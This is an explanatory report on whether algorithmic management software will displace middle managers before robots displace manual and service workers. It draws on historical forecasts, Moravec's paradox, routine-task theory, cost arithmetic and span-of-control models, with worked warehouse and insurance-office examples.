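# Whether algorithmic management will displace middle managers before manual and service workers are automated

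## What the claim says and what would confirm it

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, schedule, monitor, evaluate, pay or dismiss workers, tasks that human managers once did. Researchers studying drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Lyft coined the term in 2015, although some factories were already using computers to direct labour in the 1970s. Some writers expect such software to spread faster than machines that can drive, clean, cook or stack shelves. The sequencing claim is the prediction that, as a result, middle managers will lose their jobs to software before manual and service workers lose theirs to machines.

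In a warehouse that uses algorithmic management, each picker might carry a handheld scanner that shows an aisle, a shelf and a quantity. The picker walks there, lifts the boxes onto a cart and scans them, and the next location appears. A person still does the walking and lifting, but software sets the order of the jobs and times each one, which a shift lead with a clipboard did before the scanners came in.

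### Who counts as a middle manager

Suppose this warehouse employs 213 people.

| Role | Number | Directs | Term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Picker | 200 | nobody | manual worker, paid by the hour |
| Shift lead | 10 | 20 pickers each | first-line supervisor |
| Operations manager | 2 | 5 shift leads each | middle manager |
| Site manager | 1 | 2 operations managers | middle manager |

A middle manager reports to other managers and is responsible for managers or teams below. The site manager qualifies because he or she reports to a regional director. A first-line supervisor is the lowest level of manager and directs workers who have no managerial duties. Manual and service workers earn their pay mainly by physical work or by serving customers, so the site's cleaners and canteen staff would count. Call-centre staff also serve customers, but they need a separate category because they work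 on a computer or telephone, where software could automate their tasks without a robot.

A manager's span of control is the number of people who report directly to them, which here is 20 for a shift lead and 5 for an operations manager. Each level of rank is a layer. Delayering means removing one or more layers of managers, for instance by dropping both operations managers and having all ten shift leads report to the site manager. Managerial intensity is managers as a share of all employees, here 13 out of 213, or about 6%.

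Writers on this subject often don't say exactly who they mean by middle managers. Pinsonneault and Kraemer (1993), in *The Impact of Information Technology on Middle Managers*, reviewed the research on computers and management jobs up to that time. Seven of the studies pointed towards fewer middle managers, and only one of the seven defined the term. Pinsonneault and Kraemer doubted that a first-level supervisor does much the same job as a manager just below the junior executives. The warehouse example supports their doubt, because nearly all the work the scanner does used to be the shift lead's and very little of it was the operations manager's.

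Still, software that does a shift lead's tasks can eliminate an operations manager's job, because firms employ some managers to manage other managers. Suppose the scanners reduce the managerial time each picker requires so much that one shift lead can supervise 40 pickers. The warehouse then needs only five shift leads and one operations manager. Six managerial jobs have gone, one of them in the middle layer, even though the software does none of an operations manager's tasks.

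If the warehouse instead buys robots that replace 100 pickers, and spans stay the same, the remaining 100 pickers need five shift leads and one operations manager, so the same six managerial jobs disappear. The two cases have the same number of managers but differ in the number of pickers and in managerial intensity, which falls to about 3% with the scanners and stays between 6% and 7% with the robots. The warehouse with scanners could also win more orders because it is cheaper to run, and at 400 pickers it would need ten shift leads again.

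### Three versions and their tests

The claim that middle managers will be displaced before manual and service workers can mean that managers' tasks will be automated first, that their jobs will disappear first within a firm, or that their jobs will disappear first across the economy. People who argue about the claim often defend one version with evidence for another.

The task version of the claim is a prediction about who or what does the work. To confirm it, an observer would need to find software that routinely assigns, schedules and evaluates work without a supervisor approving each decision, in workplaces where people still do the lifting, driving and cleaning. Workplaces where robots lift while people still plan the shift would count against it. This version also needs a starting date, because forklifts, conveyor belts and dishwashers took over physical tasks long before scheduling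 software existed. "First" can therefore only refer to the tasks that people still do today. The answer may also differ between managerial tasks. For example, a warehouse scanner is very good at choosing a picker's next shelf but cannot settle a quarrel between two pickers.

The firm version predicts that a firm that adopts algorithmic management will displace middle managers before manual and service workers. Displacement here means a fall in the number of people employed in a role because a technology does their tasks. Payroll data by role, from before and after adoption, can test this prediction when compared with data from similar firms that did not adopt. Managerial intensity should drop at the adopters while the number of hourly workers holds steady. The firm version fails if the adopters keep their managers or shed hourly workers sooner.

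Several things can distort this test. Firms cut layers of management in a recession with or without new software, and a manager whose title changes to "senior specialist" drops out of the count while still working there. A company whose drivers are contractors has almost no manual workers on its payroll, so its managerial intensity looks high regardless of what its app does. A short study could also miss delayed effects. One analysis in Pinsonneault and Kraemer's review, covering American industries from 1975 to 1985, found that the full effect of computer spending took up to five years to appear.

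The economy version predicts that a country's total number of middle managers will fall before its total number of manual and service workers does. National employment statistics could test this if they cover a long enough period to distinguish a lasting change from a recession. A lasting fall in middle managers while manual and service employment holds steady would support the prediction, though researchers would still have to show that software caused it. A fall in manual and service jobs while middle management grows would refute it.

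Either the firm version or the economy version can be true while the other is false. If managers laid off by firms that adopt algorithmic management find jobs at other firms, the firm version is true and the economy version is false. Alternatively, a company that dispatches workers by app and never had many managers may take customers from older companies that had many. Managerial jobs would then disappear across the economy even though no firm had replaced a manager with software.

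Much of the recent debate relies on exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that a technology could do or speed up. Even if operations managers were rated at 60% and pickers at 10%, those ratings would not confirm the sequencing claim. They don't show whether firms hand the tasks over to the technology, so they don't settle even the task version of the claim. Nor do they show what managers do with the time they save, which matters for the version about jobs.

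Older research on computers gives reason for caution here, because it found mixed effects on management. At one shoe manufacturer, as Pinsonneault and Kraemer recount, new systems for merchandising and production planning accompanied a 17% cut in clerical staff and a rise of more than 22% in managerial staff. This before-and-after comparison at a single company proves little about computers in general, but it shows that the number of managers can grow while software takes over clerical work. A study of 53 American state employment agencies suggested one reason. Automation freed lower managers from routine tasks, their superiors noticed and passed some of their own work down, and the next rank up did the same. However, an interview study of 19 insurance companies found fewer levels of management after computerisation.

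Pinsonneault and Kraemer attribute the conflicting findings to differences in who holds the power to decide. Top managers who controlled both computing and the organisation's wider decisions tended to use computers to cut middle managers, while middle managers who had a say used similar technology to add to their own numbers. Exposure to the technology could be identical in both cases. Their evidence was preliminary, consisting of a classification of earlier studies and one case study. *Middle Management Downsizing*, their 1997 follow-up, still described thirty years of inconsistent findings.

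### Forecasts from 1955 to 2025

In the early 1950s, it was already common to predict that computers would eliminate middle management, often by 1980. Russell Ackoff, a pioneer of operations research, forecast in *Automatic Management* (1955) that scientific research would make management increasingly automatic. The forecast that later writers kept returning to was Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler's 1958 description of management in the 1980s.

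Their reasoning, as Pinsonneault and Kraemer summarise it along with that of like-minded authors, starts from what middle managers did all day: they carried information between the top of the firm and the managers who ran operations. Computers would carry it instead, and top managers would go around the middle in both directions. Most of the remaining middle managers would see their jobs become routine and sink towards the operational level, while a smaller group would rise into more creative work at the top. The firm would come to look like an hourglass. This is the firm version, and it concerns middle managers in the strict sense, since first-line supervisors stay on in the lower bulb with the clerks. But it is only half of the sequencing claim, because it ranks managers against other managers and gives no date for the automation of manual work. (Herbert Simon supplied something closer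 to the missing half in 1960, when he argued that machines would match the flexible human brain well before they matched flexible eyes, hands and legs.)

Leavitt's emphasis soon shifted to how the job would change. Speaking to training directors, Leavitt (1963), in *The Manager Of Tomorrow*, expected line managers over the next 10 or 15 years to become "eggheads" who analysed more, guessed less, and made fewer but bigger decisions. He also argued that the computer would reach managers themselves because it was a tool for making decisions, whereas time-and-motion study, the previous wave of management technology, had affected hourly workers most.

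In a 1968 opinion piece, *Will Management Be Automated By 1975*, Louis Rader of General Electric answered that it depended on what automation meant. He said yes if it meant systems planning, the latest machines, quick reaction to customers and mathematics beyond simple arithmetic. If it meant that firms could make every decision in advance and do without business judgement, skill and entrepreneurship, his answer was in effect "not by 1975 or ever". Rader was writing about management as a whole, without distinguishing ranks, and he made a prediction about tasks, so no change in the number of managers by 1975 could have shown it to be wrong.

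Marshall Brain's *Manna* (2003), a work of fiction, depicts the full sequence, managers first and workers later. A burger chain installs a program on a PC in the back of each restaurant. The program reads the cash registers and the time clock, works out when the bins will be full, and talks each employee through the job over a headset, down to where to put the wet-floor sign. The chain then cuts more than 3,000 store employees, mostly managers and assistant managers, and saves nearly $100 million a year. It has about 1,000 outlets, each run by one manager and a couple of assistants, so the cuts remove roughly all of its store management.

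Brain calls these people middle management, but an assistant manager in a burger restaurant is a first-line supervisor. Only the store manager, who answers to head office and has assistants below, could plausibly be called a middle manager. So the story fits the firm version for the bottom of the hierarchy, and regional managers and head-office staff hardly appear in it. The robots arrive more than a decade later, because until then they lack vision. Once a chip company sells a vision module for $8,000, the software that used to direct teenagers in the restaurant directs robots there. Even the novella does not keep strictly to this order, since automated checkouts and burger-flipping machines are already putting people out of work in the second chapter, before the vision breakthrough.

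Peter Reinhardt, of the software company Segment, thought the first half of the claim was already happening. In *replacing middle management with APIs* (2015), he described Uber's system as an API, an interface through which one program calls on another. Uber's API takes a credit card and two locations and sends out a driver. He wrote that such software layers remove "a huge amount of middle management". He argued that workers "below the API" get no training that leads anywhere and have no path to the jobs above it, and that the engineers above have every incentive to automate those workers, including drivers, once the technology exists. Reuven Gorsht took up the argument the same year in the World Economic Forum's *Could machines replace middle management?*, calling the removal of managers "merely an interim step" towards removing human labour from some industries altogether.

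Neither of them counted managers. The tasks they list, such as dispatching, routing and paying a driver, belong to a dispatcher or a first-line supervisor, so they are good evidence for the task version of the claim but not much evidence for the other two. Reinhardt's other main example also fits poorly with the claim that manual work outlasts management, because the designers who redraw logos through 99designs, an online design marketplace, are below the API too, and their work is not physical.

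The most ambitious account is Davidson and Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note for the research organisation Forethought. They expect physical production to grow in stages, starting with "AI-directed human labour". Manual workers would wear phones or other sensors, and AI would watch them, advise each one in real time and coordinate large projects. They place this stage before fully autonomous robot factories because it requires advances in thinking but not in robotics. They guess that it could raise physical output about tenfold: a factor of two from better individual workers, three from better-run organisations, and two from people who move into manual work because their cognitive labour is no longer useful.

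That last factor makes this a much bolder prediction than Brain's or Reinhardt's. Manual employment would grow, perhaps to double its size, before robots take over, rather than just outlast management. Davidson and Hadshar never single out managers, who would lose their jobs along with everyone else whose work is mainly cognitive. Their account would therefore fit a world in which accountants, programmers and middle managers all lost their jobs while warehouses kept hiring. That world would also fit the economy version of the sequencing claim, even if the software that replaced the managers never gave warehouse workers instructions.

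## Task features that decide what is automated first

Davidson and Hadshar's forecast rests on a distinction between thinking and moving that Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of artificial intelligence research, drew in his 1960 essay *The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?* Langlois (2002) examines the essay closely in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*. Simon's essay gives less support than its reputation suggests to the claim about which kind of work is automated first.

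### Simon on brains, hands and legs

By 1960 machines supplied most of the economy's power and had taken over many simple, repetitive jobs that involved looking at and handling objects. Simon thought people kept their greatest comparative advantage in three abilities: solving all sorts of problems, using their senses and hands flexibly, and walking over rough or smooth ground to wherever the first two were needed.

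Comparative advantage depends on how a computer's lead over people varies from task to task. Simon supposed that a computer did arithmetic a thousand times faster than a bookkeeper but took dictation only a hundred times faster than a stenographer. Firms would then employ fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers, even though the computer was faster than both. Similarly, if computers were a hundred times faster than executives at investment decisions but only ten times faster at handling employees' grievances, computers would make the investments and executives would hear the grievances. This division of work holds as long as computer time is scarce. Once a machine can hear grievances for less than an executive's pay, comparative advantage no longer protects the executive's salary.

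The claim that middle managers will be displaced before manual workers assumes an order of automation that does come from Simon. He said that matching the brain's problem-solving was "not far off" and that he would be surprised if it took more than a decade, but that "we are much further from replacing the eyes, the hands, and the legs."

But he expected the people still at work to include hand-and-eye workers whose tasks cost too much to automate, maintenance crews, designers, personal service workers, and bosses, who deal with whatever isn't routine. Although he expected firms to need less supervision, Langlois reads him as predicting that, as automation went on, people would leave the remaining assembly work and routine maintenance for design, management and personal service. That would displace factory workers before middle managers, the reverse of the order this report examines.

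### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec described a similar ordering in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He wrote that computers could fairly easily reach an adult's level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. Researchers call this Moravec's paradox. He argued that evolution has spent about a billion years on senses and movement, and perhaps less than 100,000 years on abstract thought, which seems hard only because people are new to it. He did not consider the barrier permanent. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he compared the best robots of the day to simple invertebrates and expected a thousandfold increase in computing power to make reptile-like senses and movement possible within a decade.

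Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, uses evolution to predict which tasks AI will automate first. Natural selection has refined seeing and moving for so long that nearly everyone does them well, while at newer skills the best people are far ahead of the median. A wide gap between the median person and the best, given equal training, therefore suggests that AI will take over a task early. By this rule, large-scale management should be automated early, because senior managers differ enormously in ability, and the work of mechanics, plumbers and surgeons should be automated late. Erdil expects AI to take on substantial parts of high-level management and make managers more productive, but he expects people to keep the roles for social and legal reasons. He also thinks a shortage of training data will be especially severe in management. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based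 AI automation exposure index*, scored about 19,000 work tasks along the lines of Erdil's argument and found management among the most exposed occupations, but these scores aren't evidence for the paradox because they were built from it.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan writes in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has tested the paradox. He thinks the pattern comes from which problems researchers find interesting. Judging how bright an image is comes easily to both people and machines, and predicting stock prices is hard for both, so neither gets much attention. When researchers leave out such tasks, the remaining ones seem to be either easy for people and hard for machines or the reverse. Narayanan also notes that computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until deep learning transformed the field around 2012, mostly with ideas older than Moravec's book. Robotics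 could improve just as abruptly.

That objection matters more for how long the gap lasts than for which jobs are automated first. Software already plans warehouse shifts, and robots still struggle with untidy rooms. But the paradox gives no estimate of the gap's length, and managers whose jobs are at risk two years before their workers' are in a very different position from those whose jobs are at risk thirty years before.

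### The routine-task model and where it breaks

Economists have usually sorted tasks by whether they are routine and whether they are manual. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) call a task routine if machines can do it by following programmed rules. A task is non-routine if nobody understands its rules well enough to program them, even if most adults do it without effort. Autor and colleagues also separated manual tasks from tasks that involve analysis or dealing with people, and predicted what computers would do in each of the four resulting cases. The earliest treatment of this question they knew of was Simon's.

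| | Routine | Non-routine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Analysis and dealing with people | Record-keeping, calculation, a bank teller's work: computers replace much of the labour | Medical diagnosis, legal writing, selling, managing others: computers make the workers more productive |
| Manual | Picking or sorting, repetitive assembly: computers replace much of the labour | Cleaning, truck driving: computers have little effect either way |

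In a warehouse, these predictions run against the sequencing claim: computers replace the pickers and help their managers.

American data up to 1998 fit the model fairly well. Autor and colleagues combined official job descriptions with census and survey data, and measured each kind of task on a scale where the 1960 average was 50. By 1998 the average for non-routine interactive tasks, which include managing people, had risen to 62, while the average for routine cognitive tasks had fallen to 44. The average for routine manual tasks rose until about 1980 and then fell to 49. The shift from routine to non-routine work was concentrated in the industries that computerised fastest.

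Modern AI breaks the link between explicit rules and automation. Two of the non-routine tasks that Autor and colleagues named were driving through city traffic and reading the scrawl on a personal cheque. A system trained on examples can learn such tasks without anyone writing down the rules. As Narayanan notes, self-driving cars are already on the road and are much safer than human drivers. (Autor and colleagues had been careful to write "at present", and they mentioned neural networks in a footnote as a technology under development.)

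Researchers disagree about how much of the model still holds. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) keeps the distinction between routine and non-routine tasks but grants that AI can handle some non-routine tasks with clear goals. *What Work is AI Actually Doing?* (2025) calls the two categories insufficient now that AI research extends to creativity and social intelligence. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, instead divide work by whether anyone can measure it. A manager's job includes both kinds of work. Software can time every warehouse pick and rank shift leads by output, but there is no good measure of whether an operations manager is training the right successor.

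Autor and colleagues pointed out in 2003 that computers could take over the routine parts of a mostly non-routine job. They gave the example of an on-board computer that directs a taxi.

### Eight features of a task

If a job can split like this, the features of its individual tasks are a better guide than its title to when machines will take it over.

Software can take on a task quickly if the inputs are already digital. A program that drafts next week's rota needs contracts, holiday requests and an order forecast, all of which the firm has in databases. A machine that mops the canteen must first detect where the chairs are and what someone has spilled. But some of a middle manager's most useful information, such as the real reason a good shift lead is thinking of leaving, never reaches a database either.

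Physical variability is the obstacle Simon had in mind when he wrote about hands and legs. He saw two ways around it, which were to make the machine adaptable or to make its surroundings predictable. Langlois gives the example of railway companies, which laid track because locomotives could not cross open country. Warehouses that store everything in identical bins have made the surroundings predictable for robots in the same way, but nobody has done this to the home kitchens where cleaners work. The approach does not succeed in every workplace, and the automat, a self-service restaurant, failed to displace waiters.

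Approving a timesheet involves no physical variation, but managers face other kinds of surprises. Langlois distinguishes variation within a known set of possibilities, which machines handle well, from events outside that set, which firms pass up the hierarchy to adaptable people. Software with access to the on-call list can replace a picker who fails to turn up, but the operations manager has to deal with the problem if a supplier's factory burns down.

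How easily a firm can check the result also affects what it automates first. Catalini and colleagues compare the cost of automating a task, which keeps falling, with the cost of verifying the output, which depends on scarce human time. They attribute the early success of chatbots and image generators to people being able to judge the output in seconds. By this standard, picking is a better candidate for automation than much of management. A scan immediately confirms that the picker took the right box, but a bad promotion may take two years to show, and the firm still won't know how the rejected candidate would have done. Catalini and colleagues expect competition to push firms into using some systems they can't properly verify, so the difficulty of checking may delay automation without preventing it.

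The harm an error does varies as much within management as between managers and workers. A rota with one person too many wastes a day's pay, while an unjustified dismissal can end in court. Errors in manual tasks range from a robot dropping a carton to a driverless forklift hitting someone. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) finds that moving from good to near-perfect accuracy can cost orders of magnitude more than reaching good accuracy. It is therefore often cheapest to have a machine do part of a task and a person do the rest.

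Some tasks need a person whom others trust or can hold responsible. Warehouse pickers have little reason to care whether a person or a program chose the next shelf, but they do care who dismisses them. In Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), a summary of a talk, the economist Luis Garicano gives three reasons why AI cannot hold authority in an organisation. People keep what they know to themselves unless they trust the listener, someone must be liable when a decision does harm, and people who can't judge an outcome judge whether the process was fair. These reasons do little to protect picking and cleaning from automation, although patients do need to trust the aide who washes them. Nor do they make it impossible to automate management, since a company can let software dismiss people and accept the resentment and lawsuits.

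Hardware costs are a reason to automate the manager's tasks first. Rota software runs on computers and phones that the firm already owns. Each site that uses picking robots needs arms, grippers, sensors and someone to repair them.

Software is also easier to copy than robots, which widens the difference. A program that works in one warehouse can be installed in a thousand others at very little cost, but each additional robot needs its own hardware. Li and colleagues estimated that if each firm had to develop its own system, automation would be worthwhile for about 11% of the pay attached to tasks that involve visual inspection or recognition. The share rises sharply if a single system can serve every firm with the same task. Expense approval is similar enough across firms to benefit from this, whereas knowing which depot manager always exaggerates a staff shortage is useful in only one company.

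Finally, whether automating some of a job's tasks removes the worker depends on how those tasks are tied together. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) models a job made of two tasks. In a weak bundle, the firm can give one task to AI and leave the worker a narrower job. In a strong bundle, it can't separate the tasks, so AI improves the work but the person stays. The picker's job was a weak bundle, since the scanner took over deciding where to go next and left the walking and lifting. An operations manager's job looks stronger, because the person who hears about a quarrel on the night shift is also the one who can change the rota to end it. Garicano's example in the talk is radiology. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton warned that AI would displace radiologists, but hospitals are now hiring them in record numbers and they are among the best-paid specialists. Besides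 reading scans, they talk to patients, advise surgeons and decide hard cases.

Gans (2026) shows in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* that keeping a bundle of tasks intact can preserve a top job while eliminating the less expert role that used to do the automated task. For instance, an operations manager might keep their job by using software to draft the rota, and no longer need the shift lead who used to draft it.

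Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, find an exception to Simon's reasoning. When AI performs several consecutive steps as one chain, comparative advantage can fail to predict who does each step. A supervisor might write a better note about a late delivery than software does, but if software handles the steps before and after, the delay from waiting for the supervisor could outweigh the benefit of the better note.

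### When a machine is cheaper

A firm that only wants to cut costs will replace people with a machine when

annual machine cost + running cost + human checking + expected cost of errors < wage bill for the same output.

The annual machine cost is the purchase price spread over the years of use, or a subscription fee. Running cost covers power, computing and repairs. The expected cost of errors is the number of decisions a year times the error rate times the average loss per error, minus what people's mistakes would have cost. Suppose software makes 100,000 shelf assignments a year and gets 1% wrong, at a loss of $2 each. Those errors cost $2,000. If it also decides 20 dismissals a year, and 5% of them lead to a $50,000 settlement, those errors cost $50,000. Bundling tasks into jobs affects the wage savings, because the firm can count only the wages it stops paying.

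An invented warehouse shows how this can determine which jobs are automated first. It employs 200 pickers at $45,000 a year and ten first-line supervisors at $75,000. Software costing $150,000 a year can do 40% of the supervisors' hours. A robot that matches one picker costs $50,000 a year now and $30,000 some years later. For simplicity, these prices include running costs, checking and errors.

| | Wage bill | Saving per year now | Saving per year with cheaper robots |
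| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervision software | $750,000 | $150,000, if six supervisors can do the remaining work | $150,000 on the same condition |
| Picking robots | $9,000,000 | none, since each robot costs $5,000 more than a picker | $3,000,000, if robots replace all 200 pickers |

The software pays off first because it does the work of four supervisors, which costs $300,000 in wages, for half that price. But it saves money only if the warehouse cuts supervisor jobs. Keeping all ten supervisors with lighter workloads would cost $150,000 more than before, and cutting two would only break even. Cutting four would mean pooling the remaining work into six jobs, which may be difficult in a building that runs day and night, and each supervisor would then be responsible for 33 pickers instead of 20.

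The pickers' wage bill, however, is twelve times the supervisors'. Software that replaced every supervisor could save this site at most $750,000 a year, while robots that took over a tenth of the picking would replace $900,000 in wages. Developers therefore have a strong reason to work on robots, despite the greater difficulty, and the more money goes into robots, the shorter the software's lead is likely to be. But software is easy to copy, so a modest saving at each site can still add up to a good business across thousands of sites.

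Saved time is also easier to turn into job cuts when many people do the same job. In a warehouse with 200 full-time pickers and 10 full-time supervisors, a tool that saves everyone 5% of their hours frees the equivalent of ten pickers' jobs. It frees only half a supervisor's job, so the warehouse would probably keep all 10 supervisors.

Even where the software pays for itself, the four people it displaces are first-line supervisors. The two operations managers above them would each direct three supervisors instead of five. Whether the firm keeps both managers depends on how much of a manager's time each supervisor takes.

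## Economic models of how many managers a firm needs

The coordination cost is the managerial time that each subordinate requires. If each shift lead takes up an eighth of an operations manager's week, the manager can direct eight of them, so the span of control is one divided by the coordination cost. Economists have built several models of what sets this cost and how AI might change it. The results of these models follow from their assumptions and are not forecasts.

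### From spans to headcounts

Suppose a firm has 1,000 workers and each manager directs up to eight people. The firm needs 125 first-line supervisors, 16 managers above them, two above those, and one person at the top, for a total of 144 managers in four layers. The table compares this firm with one where software lets each manager direct up to 12 people and with one where robots have replaced half the workers.

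| Firm | Workers | Span | First-line supervisors | Middle managers | Head | All managers | Layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Today | 1,000 | 8 | 125 | 18 | 1 | 144 | 4 |
| Software widens spans | 1,000 | 12 | 84 | 7 | 1 | 92 | 3 |
| Robots replace half the workers | 500 | 8 | 63 | 8 | 1 | 72 | 3 |

The robots remove 72 managers, while the wider spans of control remove 52. Machines that do no managerial work can therefore displace more managers than software that does much of it. As in the warehouse with 213 people, the two cases differ in managerial intensity, which stays at 12.6% after the robots arrive but drops to 8.4% after the spans widen.

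The robot row is based on the assumption that robots need no management. If breakdowns and unusual cases made each robot take up as much managerial time as the worker it replaced, the firm would keep all 144 managers.

Wider spans also eliminate a larger share of middle managers than of first-line supervisors. The firm loses about a third of its supervisors but 11 of its 18 middle managers. The number of supervisors is roughly the number of workers divided by the span, and the number of managers just above them is roughly the number of workers divided by the span squared, so a wider span reduces the second group proportionally more. This happens only if the software helps managers at every level. If it helps only first-line supervisors, as a warehouse scanner mostly does, and spans above them stay at eight, the firm keeps 84 supervisors and 13 middle managers, and both groups shrink by roughly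 30%.

### Managers as problem solvers

This arithmetic takes the span as given. Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, explains where it comes from. In his theory, a firm is a knowledge hierarchy in which workers learn to solve the common or easy problems and pass the hard ones up to specialists. This makes sense when it is hard to find out in advance who can solve a given problem. Workers don't have to learn everything, and specialists spend their time only on problems the workers couldn't solve.

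Suppose that each clerk in an insurance office handles one claim a day and can settle a share z of claims alone. Each remaining claim takes up a fraction h of a manager's day. Each clerk then needs h × (1 − z) of a manager, so the span, or the number of clerks one manager can supervise, is 1 / (h × (1 − z)). If clerks settle 75% of claims alone and each remaining claim takes half a manager's day, each clerk needs 0.125 of a manager and the span is 8.

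Technology can make it easier for workers to acquire knowledge or to ask for help. Better training might let clerks settle 87.5% of claims alone, which would double a manager's span to 16 clerks. A system that shows the manager the whole file might halve the time per question, which would also double the span, provided the clerks know as much as before.

Easier communication may not reduce the number of managers a firm needs. When asking is easy, the firm can save money by hiring clerks who know less and ask more. Making knowledge easier to acquire reduces the number of questions, whereas making communication easier increases it but shortens each question.

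*Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) includes a simple version of the hierarchy that shows how large this second effect can be. A person with knowledge z earns w + ½kz², where w is the pay for time and k sets the premium for knowledge. Experts know everything, so they earn w + ½k. For each small increase in a clerk's knowledge, the clerk's pay rises at a rate of kz and the firm's spending on experts falls at a rate of h × (w + ½k). The firm does best when these rates are equal, at z = h(k + 2w) / 2k. The table applies this formula to an office of 1,000 clerks, with w set to 1.

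| Case | Time per question (h) | Knowledge premium (k) | Claims that clerks settle alone | Span | Supervisors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0.5 | 1.0 | 75% | 8 | 125 |
| Cheaper communication | 0.25 | 1.0 | 37.5% | 6.4 | 157 |
| Cheaper knowledge | 0.5 | 0.8 | 87.5% | 16 | 63 |

Here easier communication adds 32 supervisors. With other starting values it would remove some, so once a firm can change whom it hires, easier communication can raise or lower the number of managers. Making knowledge easier to acquire lowers it in every case. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2006), in *Organization and inequality in a knowledge economy*, extended the theory to a whole economy of people with different skill levels, where the two improvements have opposite effects on wage inequality.

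The theory covers only the part of a manager's job that involves answering questions. It leaves out drawing up rotas, timing work and dismissing people, which are the tasks that algorithmic management has taken over. Under the theory, an in-house lawyer who advises 50 salespeople would also be a problem solver, even though none of them reports to the lawyer.

### AI agents in the hierarchy

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023, revised 2025) adds AI to this hierarchy. Its managers work the way Alfred Sloan of General Motors described in 1924: "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions." Knowledge and problem difficulty are both measured from 0 to 1, and a person can solve any problem whose difficulty is below their knowledge level. People with less knowledge become workers, and people with more become solvers. If knowledge is spread evenly and each question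 takes half of a solver's time, the dividing line is about 0.76, so about 24% of people are solvers.

Knowledge is fixed in this model, so the complication in the insurance office does not arise, and faster communication always means fewer solvers. If the time per question falls to a quarter, the share of solvers halves to about 12%. Whether better communication cuts management therefore depends on whether firms then hire less-skilled workers, and the effect could take years of staff turnover to appear.

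Ide and Talamàs then add AI agents that all have the same level of knowledge and can do anything a person with that knowledge can do. They assume computing power is plentiful, so human time is the scarce resource. The effect depends on whether the AI's knowledge is above or below the dividing line.

In Ide and Talamàs's model, a basic AI, with a knowledge level of 0.425, provides cheap routine labour. The extra routine work produces more hard problems, so firms want more solvers, and the most knowledgeable human workers move up to become solvers. An advanced AI, with a knowledge level of 0.85, is a cheap solver, so firms need fewer human solvers and the least knowledgeable of them go back to routine work. The remaining solvers have wider spans than before. AI therefore draws people into managerial work until its knowledge exceeds that of the weakest managers, after which it pushes people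 out.

The same AI system can be basic in one economy and advanced in another. When the time per question falls from a half to a quarter, the dividing line between basic and advanced rises from 0.76 to 0.88, so an AI at 0.85 changes from advanced to basic. Ide and Talamàs therefore argue that one technology could push people up the hierarchy in rich countries and down it in poor ones.

They also consider AI that can give advice but cannot do the work itself, because it isn't capable enough or regulators forbid it. Only the least knowledgeable workers use it, in place of a human solver. These workers gain more than they would from AI that works on its own, although total output is lower.

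In 2025, they thought firms were treating generative AI as a basic co-worker, because advertisements for junior office jobs had fallen after ChatGPT's release while those for executives had risen. Even if they were right then, this may change, because the model's predictions reverse once AI passes the capability threshold.

The model covers only cognitive work, and Ide and Talamàs treat AI-powered robots as a separate technology that may arrive later. It can therefore be used to compare AI's effects on clerks and their supervisors, but not on manual workers such as pickers or cleaners. It also has only two layers, so its solvers are first-line supervisors rather than middle managers. Ide and Talamàs report that many of their results, such as who gains from AI, carry over to hierarchies with more layers.

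The model has no unemployment because it assumes there is more work than people and AI together can do. In an extension, Ide and Talamàs instead assume there is more computing power than the available work requires. Everyone who knows less than the AI then becomes unemployed, while the most knowledgeable people keep working on the problems it can't solve. In office work, this implies that less knowledgeable workers would lose their jobs before managers do.

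Another assumption is that knowledge fits on a single scale, so that an AI at 0.85 can do everything a person at 0.8 can. *The Turing Valley* (2024) instead lets people and machines have different strengths. A person can then be worth more handling only the problems the machine can't solve than working alone. Each of these problems takes as long as doing the job from scratch, so the person handles no more problems than when working alone, only different ones. The person can therefore stay above the machine in the hierarchy without having more knowledge than the machine.

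### A limit on the span

None of this gives a formula for how the span changes as AI improves. Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, supplies one. The author, who works at Microsoft, revised the paper in September 2026. A firm has a stock K of AI that reduces the time managers spend on each subordinate, and γ measures how effective it is. The coordination cost starts at c0, but a part of it, f, is beyond what AI can remove:

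coordination cost = f + (c0 − f) / (1 + γK)

The span is one divided by this:

S = (1 + γK) / (c0 + fγK)

If c0 = 0.125 (five hours of a 40-hour week per subordinate) and f = 0.05 (two hours), the span is 8 without AI and about 15 when γK = 4. It can never exceed 20, because two hours each for 20 people fills the week. If f is zero, the span reaches 40 at γK = 4 and keeps growing as γK rises. The table shows the results for the firm with 1,000 workers.

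| γK | Span if f = 0.05 | Managers | Span if f = 0 | Managers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 8 | 144 | 8 | 144 |
| 1.25 | 12 | 92 | 18 | 61 |
| 4 | about 15 | 73 | 40 | 26 |
| No limit | approaches 20 | 54 | no limit | 1 |

With f at 0.05, most of the reduction in managers comes at low values of γK. Raising γK from 0 to 1.25 removes 52 managers, and all increases beyond 4 remove only 19 more. The value of f also determines whether the firm keeps any middle managers. At a span of 20, it still has three between the head and 50 supervisors, but at a span of 40, its 25 supervisors report directly to the head.

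f stands for decisions at points where work could go in very different directions and trying both would be too expensive. Farach's example is a newspaper editor who decides whether to run a contested story after AI has drafted the routine briefs. In a warehouse, software can compare two draft rotas before anyone works either of them, so choosing a rota adds little to f, while deciding whether to close the night shift adds more.

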